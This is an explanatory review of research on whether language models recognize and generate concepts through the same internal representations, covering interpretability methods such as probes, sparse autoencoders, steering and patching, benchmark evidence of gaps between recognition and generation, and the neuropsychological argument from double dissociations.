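# Do neural networks recognize and generate concepts with the same internal representation?

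## What would it mean for recognition and generation to share a representation?

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible continuation is. People use the same network to judge text and to write it. Recognition means detecting that a concept is present in the input, such as that a poem is a sonnet or that a name belongs to no real country. Generation means producing output that expresses a concept or is an example of it. Neural networks are often better at one than the other, and researchers disagree about what this gap reveals. The network may have separate machinery for each ability. Or it may form a single representation, a pattern of internal activity that carries information about the concept and that later computation can use, but use it well for one ability and badly for the other.

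Whether recognition and generation share a representation matters in practice because many researchers hope to control a model by finding where it represents a concept and changing the activity there. This works only if the activity that registers a concept also drives the output.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, questions about places that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model's internal activity separated invented names from real ones, but the model still answered most of the questions as if the places existed. Invented names make a cleaner test than obscure real ones because nobody has to find out what the training data contained. As *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, points out, their non-existence is certain by construction. The benchmark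 also found that models behave on such concepts much as they do on rare ones, so invented names like Norlandia can stand in for rare concepts too.

### One question on its way through a transformer

Gemma, like most current language models, is a decoder-only transformer. The question about Norlandia enters it as a row of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has no entry for "Norlandia", so the name enters in pieces, the first of which is "Nor". The embedding matrix stores one vector for every token, and the model looks up the vector for each token of the question. In Gemma 2-2B-it such a vector holds 2,304 numbers. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream at its position, a vector that each of the model's 26 layers reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives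 the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the two parts of the layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes that sum through a matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Because no head uses later positions, the vector at "capital" contains no information about Norlandia, which comes later in the prompt, while the vector at the last token can hold information about the whole question.

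The feed-forward part has thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors. One determines which pattern in the residual stream activates the neuron, and the other, which points in a different direction, is what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active.

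After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. (In some models, one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying.) Suppose "The" gets the highest probability. The program running the model appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer reads "The capital of Norlandia is" followed by a city. Because the layers only add to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores, rescaling aside, as a sum with one term for each attention head and feed-forward block. A researcher can therefore ask which parts raised the score of "The" and which raised the score of "Unfortunately".

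The network applies the same weights in the same order to the tokens of the question and to the tokens of its own answer, with no switch from reading to writing. It can use information in its answer only if that information reaches the right token position in time. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, emphasizes the last prompt token, because attention gives it access to everything before it and the network produces the first word of the answer from its state.

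### Where recognition stops and generation starts

Since the architecture has no switch between recognition and generation, researchers have to define the boundary themselves. They define it by task, by token position or by direction, and their choice changes what counts as a gap between the two.

Drawn by task, recognition is what happens when someone hands the model an example and wants a verdict ("Is Norlandia a real country?"), and generation is what happens when someone wants a product ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal language theory, applies this division without putting any question into words. The same weights act as a generator when a program samples tokens from them, and as a recognizer when it uses them to compute the probability of a given string:

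$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The paper argues that this does not make the two tasks the same, because a probability comes without a parse tree and so falls short of recognition in the full sense. The probability does lack a parse tree. A user can ask a model to write one out, but then the recognition is generated text, as is every "yes" or "no". This weakens the division by task, because a wrong verdict may mean that the model failed to register the concept, or that it registered the concept but failed to express it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports the second kind of failure, in which internal activity encodes the direction of causation but the yes/no answer does not convey it.

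Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, separate recognition from generation by token position instead. They gave models short texts to judge, for grammaticality or plausibility among other things, and measured how much internal activity revealed about the correct verdict, separately over the tokens of the text and those of the answer. They use this division for analysis and don't claim that models actually work in two stages. Its advantage is that both measurements come from the same run on the same task. But it can make classification awkward. The answers in their tasks were "yes" or "no", so a single "no" counts as recognition if one divides by task and as generation if one divides by position. The last prompt token is also hard to classify, because it is part of the input but its final vector produces the first token of the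 output.

The division by direction doesn't depend on the task or the position. A list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. Galeone and colleagues distinguish the detection direction, along which a concept's presence is best read, from the steering direction, which best makes the model express the concept when added to the activity. They then ask how far apart the two directions are. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine with a magnitude of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$.

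This version of the question can be answered with a number, but the answer depends on what counts as expressing the concept. This is simple for a concept like French, since both the text a model reads and the answer it writes can be in French. It is less obvious what counts as expressing that a name is unfamiliar. Galeone and colleagues take it to be declining to answer, but one could object that unfamiliarity and refusal are different concepts, and that their directions have no particular reason to coincide.

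### How researchers look inside a model

The available methods differ in what they can prove. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort them by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Probes and sparse autoencoders are on the lowest rung, where researchers observe that two things go together. Steering, ablation and patching are on the next, where researchers change the first thing and check whether the second follows. The top rung concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

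A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. For example, a researcher might run the model on fifty questions about real places and fifty about invented ones, record the residual stream $h$ at the last prompt token, and fit a vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high for invented places and low for real ones. If the probe also sorts questions it wasn't fitted on, the activity contains information that distinguishes real places from invented ones. This evidence is correlational, since the rest of the network may never use that information. The probe may also have learned the task on its own instead of detecting something the model had already worked out, so careful studies compare it with probes for control tasks. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe for refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

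Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has labelled in advance. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher trains a small separate network to re-express the activity $h$ as a much longer list $a$ in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild $h$ from that list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the usual training objective as

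$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity $\hat{h}$ and the second penalizes long lists of active entries. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector. Each entry is a feature, with its own conditions for becoming active and its own vector that it contributes to the reconstruction. Anthropic extracted millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, including features for San Francisco and for the chemist Rosalind Franklin that responded to images as well as to names in many languages. That a feature is active when a concept appears is still only a correlation. Joshi and colleagues add that quite different dictionaries can rebuild the same activity about equally well, so a neat feature need not be a unit that the model itself works with.

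Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activity on prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. If the model starts to decline questions about Norlandia when $v$ is added, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, then the change in activity caused the change in output. This does not show that the model ordinarily uses $v$ to decline, because the vector may mix several concepts or trigger a process that the model never uses without the intervention.

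In ablation, a researcher sets the output of a head, a neuron or a feature to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks which abilities get worse. If a model that normally declines questions about invented countries starts to name cities after ablation, the refusals depended on that part under the conditions of the test. This evidence is causal but easy to misread. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a network into states it never otherwise enters, and that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, so a part that mattered can appear unimportant.

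Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, inserting the output of one feed-forward block from a run on a different prompt changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". Of all these methods, patching bears most directly on whether two abilities share a representation. A researcher can record the model's state while it judges whether Norlandia is real, insert that state into a run in which the model names the capital, and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the state recorded during recognition can also drive generation, though other routes to the same output may exist. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak and that of patching and ablation as strong, though patching and ablation require much more computation.

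### Four things that two abilities can share

Recognition and generation could share weights, directions, features or circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that causally carries out one task. Shared weights are weak evidence of a shared representation, because a model uses the same weights to answer every question. Sharing in the other three senses can vary independently, as a toy network shows.

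Suppose the network's residual stream holds only two numbers, $(u, d)$. The first layer sets $u$ to 1 if the question contains an unfamiliar name and 0 otherwise; $d$ starts at 0. The second layer adds $g \cdot u$ to $d$, where $g$ is a fixed weight. For questions about whether a country is real, the output depends on $u$. For questions about a country's capital, the network outputs a refusal if $d$ exceeds one half and a city name otherwise.

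With $g = 1$, the network handles both questions about Norlandia correctly. With $g = 0$, it still gives the right verdict on the country but then names a capital for it. In each case, one set of weights performs both tasks. The verdict depends on the direction $(1, 0)$, and declining to name a capital depends on $(0, 1)$, which is at a right angle to it. With $g = 1$, the circuits partly overlap because both tasks need the first layer, but only the question about the capital needs the second.

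The toy network also shows why the place of an intervention matters. If we ask the version with $g = 1$ for the capital of France, adding 1 to $u$ before the second layer makes the network decline, but adding it after that layer doesn't change the answer. So a detection direction that fails to steer at one depth may still be part of the computation that produces the answer.

Trained networks show similar mixtures. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that accept both text and images on five tasks, each given in both forms, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. Within each model, the circuit that handled the image version of a task and the circuit that handled the text version had on average only 18% of their components in common. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer,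 between the two circuits did little harm, but swapping those that process the picture or the list did a great deal. Different components can thus do the same job, so a low overlap does not by itself show that two computations differ.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on tasks such as counting forward two weekdays or back one month. The model's activity arranged the members of each cycle in a circle, but the neurons that carried out the tasks overlapped little. Their median Jaccard index, the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number used in either, was 0.122, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. Desai and Pendharkar then silenced one task's neurons during a run on another task and filled in activity from the first task. Activity from a run with the same step,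 such as two forward, restored more of the lost performance than activity from a run with a different step, by 0.651 of the loss. They conclude that the stored state and the operation on it need separate tests. Similarly, a model could represent a concept in a similar form when recognizing and generating it, but apply the wrong operation in one of the two.

High overlap needs equally careful interpretation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two prompt styles for the same task and found that, on average, 73% of the attention heads it had tied to the task served both styles and produced the same output in each. However, a head shared by two different tasks may produce a different output in each. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore tests specificity as well as counting shared components. If a circuit is specific to task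 A, ablating it should hurt task A more than ablating task B's circuit does.

### Two rival hypotheses

Under the separate-pathways hypothesis, the network computes the concept twice, once to recognize it and once to generate it, and no internal state that represents the concept is used for both. Under the read-out hypothesis, the network computes the concept once, and recognition and generation use that same state through different later steps. Performance on the two tasks then differs when one of those steps is weak or missing.

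The toy network fits the read-out hypothesis. It would have separate pathways if the link from $u$ to $d$ were replaced by a component that sets $d$ directly from the name. Both designs can answer every question correctly, and both can fail on Norlandia in exactly the same way, the first because $g$ is 0 and the second because the added component does not work. Forcing $u$ to 0 in working versions of each distinguishes them. Both networks then accept Norlandia as real, but the read-out network names its capital, while the other still declines to name one.

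For trained models the two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| Test | Separate pathways | One representation, different read-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the state behind correct verdicts | Verdicts suffer, production survives | Both suffer |
| Patch that state into a run that produces an answer | Little change | Output moves towards the concept, if the later steps work |
| Compare features during reading and writing | Mostly different features matter | Many of the same features matter |
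| Repair a failure of production | The model has to acquire a second pathway | A change to the later steps is enough |
| Train one ability | The other stays where it was | The other moves too, if training changes the common state |

The conditions in the right-hand column are a weakness of the read-out hypothesis, because if training one ability leaves the other unchanged, its defenders can reply that the training changed only a read-out. The hypothesis would also be trivially true if any shared state counted, since both tasks start from the same embeddings of the same word fragments. It is substantive only if it requires the shared state to encode the concept itself, here the fact that the name is unfamiliar, and not just the information from which two pathways could each compute it.

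Current work supports both hypotheses. Galeone and colleagues conclude from their measurements on invented entities that detecting and acting are separate faculties. Waldis and colleagues describe models that encode a correct judgement but fail to select the matching output, as the read-out hypothesis predicts. Both could be right about the cases they studied, because the two hypotheses are ends of a scale. Recognition and generation of a concept may share a path for a network's first ten layers and follow separate paths for the remaining sixteen, and the layer where they split may differ between concepts.

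## Where do models recognize what they cannot produce, or produce what they cannot recognize?

Both hypotheses are meant to explain why a model can succeed at either recognizing or generating a concept but fail at the other. Researchers have found such gaps in both directions, and the direction depends heavily on the task. A model tends to look better at generation when it can choose its own example, and better at recognition when it has to meet strict constraints.

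### Good writing, poor judgement

People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one before they can write a good one. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models are different, because training directly rewards them for reproducing expert text and rewards recognition only where it helps with that. Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023, so the numbers are history. They stated the hypothesis as a comparison with people:

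$$g(\text{human},t) = g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t) - u(\text{model},t) > \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is generation performance on task $t$, $u$ is recognition performance, and $\epsilon$ is a margin large enough to matter. A model can therefore fit the hypothesis even if it scores higher on recognition than on generation, as long as it recognizes less well than a person who generates equally well.

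One of the two tests of recognition gave the models each task in two forms, such as writing the next line of a dialogue and choosing the next line from a list. The tasks came from 13 datasets, including dialogue, summarization and common-sense reasoning. Crowd workers judged the models' written answers and took the multiple-choice versions themselves. They also rated the datasets' human-written reference answers, which gave the human score for writing. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models scored higher than people at writing but lower at choosing, and on 7 datasets both models did.

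The gap grew when the wrong options became more plausible. On XSUM, a dataset of news articles and summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones belonged to other articles. Its accuracy fell to 19% when the wrong ones were nearly correct, while people's accuracy stayed high. To make the nearly correct summaries, the researchers swapped up to two names in the article for other names from it and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. People wrote the correct summaries, so authorship is a confound. Crowd workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's writing to the human answers, and if GPT-4 has a similar preference, part of the drop reflects style rather than a failure to notice the error.

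The other test asked models about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years saving money and sketching designs before they build a house. When the researchers asked how many times one of the friends had sketched the house, it answered "once". In the larger version of this test, a model wrote, say, an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick that summary from a list. Both models made frequent errors, even though workers had already accepted the texts as correct, and people who answered questions about the same texts did better. However, West and colleagues assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing and did not measure it. (They ran image experiments too, but used one system to draw the pictures and others to judge them, so those results say nothing about two abilities within one network.)

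The appendix of *The Generative AI Paradox* reports a case in which GPT-4 was often better at recognition than at generation. West and colleagues asked it for text that met exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 often failed, but it was often better at judging whether its attempts met the constraints. They suggest that precise constraints are easy to check and hard to satisfy. The opposite result on stories and summaries may therefore owe a lot to the freedom of the writing task, which lets a model stay with what it does well, while a recognition test gives it a case that somebody else chose, perhaps because it was difficult.

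### Right definitions, wrong examples

A model can also state what a concept is and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this failure after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way.

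To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. $f^*$ is the correct interpretation and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A person who gets the keystone right must have the correct interpretation, but a model whose interpretation falls outside $F_h$ can get the keystone right and still be wrong elsewhere.

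The experiment tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate an example under constraints (such as being about friendship and including dialogue and the word "gravity"), and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Across the models, it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing.

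A model that guesses gets half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance. Classification was the weakest ability relative to chance, but it had the lowest plain error rate, at about 28% against 40% for generation. Neither comparison is quite fair, because guessing almost never produces a valid example, and an example can also fail by breaking a constraint unrelated to the concept. The generation figures also come from only one response per model and concept, or 224 in all.

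In one of their own examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme, so here the model was better at recognition than production.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* argues against the idea of the keystone. It says that students memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either, and that without a human baseline nobody knows how many people would fail these tests. The post also objects that the material for psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, though for classification three psychologists labelled each item and the majority decided. Its last objection, that doubling inflates the results, is fair for classification,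 but its corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had never doubled.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated some of this. When they required a model to give correct classifications as well as a correct definition to pass the keystone, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also give examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. I think the stricter requirement addresses the worry that one definition is too weak a test, but neither reply replaces measuring how people perform.

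A definition is itself generated text, so the gap they found lies between stating a rule and using it to recognize or generate examples, not simply between recognition and generation. Models also have trouble judging definitions, which is a recognition task. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), every model tested accepted 69 definitions that the researchers had falsified. In some cases a model's written reasoning included a possible problem, but the model accepted the definition anyway, much as the models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* failed to express what their internal activity encoded.

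### The same test on newer models

The closest retest on newer models uses puzzles instead of familiar concepts. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tests of each rule. A model must write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five candidate pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

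Two open models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, and three proprietary ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted 400 public puzzles. They produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Accuracy on the standard task was also a poor predictor of performance on the five further tests. Kimi produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax (63% against 73%), yet passed all five tests on nearly twice as many puzzles (39% against 21%).

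Writing the program and judging the pairs were the hardest tests, so models again appear to generate better than they recognize. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model passed the judging test only if all five verdicts were right. A model that judged 90% of single pairs correctly would pass about 59% of the time. The output tests were also easier to pass, in that models often met them with the simplest valid grids they could produce.

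When judging single pairs, the models found it hardest to reject wrong grids that people had drawn while trying to solve a puzzle. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of these grids and MiniMax accepted 31%. On the new puzzles, all five models accepted between 47% and 71%. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because a puzzle's few demonstrations can fit more than one rule. GPT-4 had similar trouble with near-miss summaries, which were also plausible but wrong.

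Beger and colleagues also checked how much of the problem comes from switching between abilities. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 20.2% of trials when given one kind of test five times, and in 25.5% when given each of the five kinds once. For this model on these puzzles, most of the failures therefore came from ordinary unreliability on the same task, and testing different abilities added about five percentage points.

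Beger and colleagues' most striking result compares each model's answers with its own program. Where the program was correct and an answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They call this direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure, but a correct program and a wrong answer will rarely agree, so a low figure is nearly guaranteed. The comparison does rule out that the models were consistently following a mistaken rule. Most of the runs used low reasoning effort, so it remains unclear how much the models would improve with more computation, and there was no formal study of human solvers.

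### Contradicting one's own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. The generator is the model when it answers a question, and the validator is the same model when it checks an answer.

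A model that approves everything would look perfectly consistent, so they also asked for wrong answers. In one item, the model had to write a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374. It wrote 80167 and 98815. The researchers then showed it one of the two in a new prompt and asked whether the computation was right. "True" is the consistent verdict on 80167, and "False" on 98815. With $r = 1$ if the generator was supposed to be right and $r = -1$ if it was supposed to be wrong, an item counts as consistent when

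$$r = v(x, g(x,r))$$

where $g(x,r)$ is the answer to question $x$ and $v$ is the verdict, coded in the same way. For tasks without a clear right and wrong, such as rewriting a sentence to be funnier, the validator instead chose between the original and the rewrite in random order. Guessing gives 50% either way.

GPT-4 was consistent on 75.8% of items, GPT-3.5 on 79.1%, and the much weaker Alpaca-30B on 59.9%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on trivia questions but only 62.0% on arithmetic puzzles that require planning. The score doesn't reveal which side is at fault, and a model can also be consistently wrong. (Li and colleagues went on to narrow the gap by training.)

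Later models did much better on a similar test. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a counterexample of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer.

However, reasoning did not help on every measure. In another of their experiments, models wrote new exam-style questions, answered them and graded the answers. By its own standard, o3-mini graded incorrectly about 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 25%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning. The LessWrong post notes this discrepancy but does not explain it. Reasoning may not have helped here because the grading test included answers that the model had deliberately made slightly wrong, so the model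 had to detect small errors.

### Dialects that models read but do not write

Models tend to recognize dialects better than they produce them. For example, a customer may write in Indian English to ask a company to "prepone" a delivery, meaning to bring it forward. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) write in *DiaLLM* that a modern model will understand the request but reply in standard American English. They present this as the motivation for their work and do not measure it.

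Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, compared how well nine models understand and write eight Arabic dialects. Their test includes translation, prompts in a dialect that call for a reply in the same dialect, and English prompts that ask for a reply in a dialect, according to *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), which reuses part of it. The models understood the dialects better than they wrote them. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to use the dialects by default, because the models wrote them fluently enough when they did. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seemed to contribute to the problem, and a few examples in the prompt could overcome it.

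The results are different for the dialect of the German city of Mainz, whose words models rarely define correctly and even more rarely produce. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitized a 1966 dictionary and tested 12 open models on 1,851 of its words. One task gave the model a dialect word, such as "Schimmes", and asked for its meaning, which is hunger. The other gave the meaning and asked for the word. On average, the models got 4.24% of the meanings and 0.56% of the words right. The best scores were 6.27% for meanings and 1.51% for words.

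Part of this gap comes from the task, since the same models scored 86.89% for meanings and 58.77% for words when tested on English. The scoring was also stricter for words. Another language model judged whether a meaning matched the dictionary, so a paraphrase could pass, but a word had to match the dictionary's spelling exactly. This could reject valid answers because spelling in the dialect varies, and even its name is written both *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*.

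Still, adding examples to the prompt did not fix generation here as it had in Arabic. With 50 similar dictionary entries, Llama 3.3 70B's score on meanings rose from 6.27% to 9.24%. With five random entries, its score on words rose from 1.03% to 1.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The models seem to fail to write these words because they never learned most of them, not because they learned them and don't use them. A user would get standard German back in either case.

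A model can be better at recognizing language than at generating it and still not be good at recognizing it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three popular models on language comprehension in 12 languages. The models did well across quite different languages but worse than people in all of them. They did better in several Romance languages, including some with fewer resources, than in English.

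### A gap that people have too

Most of the evidence above comes from failures, but recognition and generation also differ in people when both work normally. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models, like people, differ in how they produce and interpret pronouns.

If a story begins "John infuriated Bill", people tend to continue it with John, because the verb suggests that he caused the event. After "John praised Bill", they tend to continue with Bill. Linguists call this implicit causality. In the generation version of the task, people continue the story freely, and researchers record whom they mention next. In the recognition version, the next sentence already begins with "He", and people must work out who "He" is.

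With both kinds of verb, people choose the subject, John, more often in the recognition version. The reason is that speakers prefer to use pronouns for subjects. In the form of Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{John} \mid \text{he}) \propto P(\text{he} \mid \text{John}) \times P(\text{John})$$

The generation version measures the last term, the chance that the story turns to John next. Recognition also depends on the chance that a speaker who means John would say "he". The two tasks can therefore give different answers even if both rely on the same expectation about John.

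Lam and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on 541 items per task, using four prompts. One asked the model to choose a name, another to continue the text, and a third to answer yes or no to whether the pronoun refers to the subject. The fourth used the same yes/no question but recorded the probability of "Yes" instead of the answer. The human figures came from an earlier experiment.

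The yes/no wording gave the most human-like results for three of the four models. With this wording, Llama 3.3 70B chose the subject more often in recognition than in generation, by 20.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and 31 points after verbs like "praise". The human differences were 16.8 and 35.2 points. But switching between the two kinds of verb changed the model's choices much less than people's, by 19.4 points compared with 47.2 in generation and 9.2 compared with 28.8 in recognition.

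Other combinations of model and wording were much less human-like. Qwen showed the effect of the verb only in recognition, and only when it had to choose a name. Given the same wording, Llama 3.1 8B showed the correct effect in recognition but reversed it in generation, while the larger Llama did not reverse it. Overall, models were more likely to show the effect in recognition than in generation, a gap that people do not have.

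Only one of the four prompts, the one to continue the text, makes the model produce a story, and the responses to it matched people's least well. The other three call for a judgement about who will come next, so many of the failures that Lam and colleagues attribute to production are failures of prediction.

The table groups the main gaps by direction. None of its later tests reuse the 2023 items, so the last column relies on related tasks.

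| Direction | Evidence | Size of the gap | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation ahead | West and colleagues, writing against choosing | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing and lost at choosing on 10 of 13 datasets | Weakness on plausible errors persists in 2026 |
| Generation ahead, partly through scoring | Beger and colleagues, grid puzzles | 63–89% correct grids; 21–58% pass all five further tests | Present in 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort |
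| Depends on scoring | Mancoridis and colleagues, use of correctly defined concepts | 28% errors in classification, 40% in generation | Related failures persist in 2026 |
| Disagreement, direction unknown | Li and colleagues, answers against verdicts | GPT-4 consistent on 75.8% of items | Narrowed to 1.5–2% contradictions for two reasoning models on a similar test; not on self-grading |
| Recognition ahead | Robinson and colleagues, Arabic dialects | Models understand dialect better than they write it | Examples in the prompt could overcome it in 2024 |
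| Recognition ahead, partly through scoring | Bui and colleagues, Mainz dialect | 4.24% of meanings, 0.56% of words | Present in open models in 2026 |
| Recognition more often ahead | Lam and colleagues, pronouns | Varies with model and wording | Smaller in the larger Llama; no newer test |

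## Can a gap in behaviour prove that there are two pathways?

Some models recognize what they cannot generate, and others do the reverse. Neuropsychologists see similar patterns in people with brain injuries. They call it a dissociation when a patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a double dissociation when two patients show opposite losses. For decades they have treated double dissociations as evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tried to apply this reasoning to language models, using the loss of reading and the loss of writing as its main comparison.

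### The argument from reading and writing

*‘I Can See Letters but Cannot Read Sentences’*, a 2025 case report, describes pure alexia, in which people lose the ability to read but can still write, spell and speak. People with pure agraphia lose the ability to write but can still read. However, pure alexia often comes with slight agraphia, and pure agraphia with slight alexia, according to *Cognitive and neuroanatomical assessment of alexia and agraphia in Japanese* (2025).

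The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), sets out what neuropsychologists assume when they argue from such patients to the structure of the mind. Applied to reading and writing, the argument runs:

1. The mind consists of components that work somewhat independently.
2. Brain damage can impair or remove a component, but it doesn't add new ones or reorganize the rest.
3. All healthy people have the same components, so researchers can combine evidence from different patients.
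4. One patient writes well and reads badly, and another reads well and writes badly.
5. Damage to a different component in each patient explains this better than any rival account.
6. So reading probably depends on a component that writing does not need, and the reverse.

The argument needs both patients because one ability may be more demanding than the other. A person with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, even though both use the knee. Even with both patients, the fifth step is an inference to the best explanation. Davies insists that a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate components, and that the argument can only shift the balance of support between theories.

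The second and third premises are easier to satisfy in a neural network than in a brain. A researcher can damage identical copies of one network in different ways, and their weights don't change afterwards. But the first premise is itself in dispute here. The argument also fits poorly with the behavioural gaps found so far, because most come from undamaged models, often different ones, that may never have learned the missing ability.

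The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because two abilities can each need a component of their own and still share others. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* (2025) recounts that the neurologist Déjerine, who described pure alexia in 1892, proposed that one region of the left hemisphere stores the word images people need for both reading and spelling. On his account, an injury that cuts this store off from visual input destroys reading but leaves writing intact. Researchers now think that the damaged areas process the shapes of words rather than just passing them on, but the idea of a shared component has survived. Saldaña Ulloa cites brain imaging in which reading and spelling engaged the same groups of neurons. Sakurai (2004), in *Varieties of Alexia From Fusiform, Posterior Inferior Temporal and Posterior Occipital Gyrus Lesions*, describes a patient who had trouble both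 reading and writing kanji, the Japanese characters that stand for whole words or parts of words, and attributes this to damage to the word images themselves.

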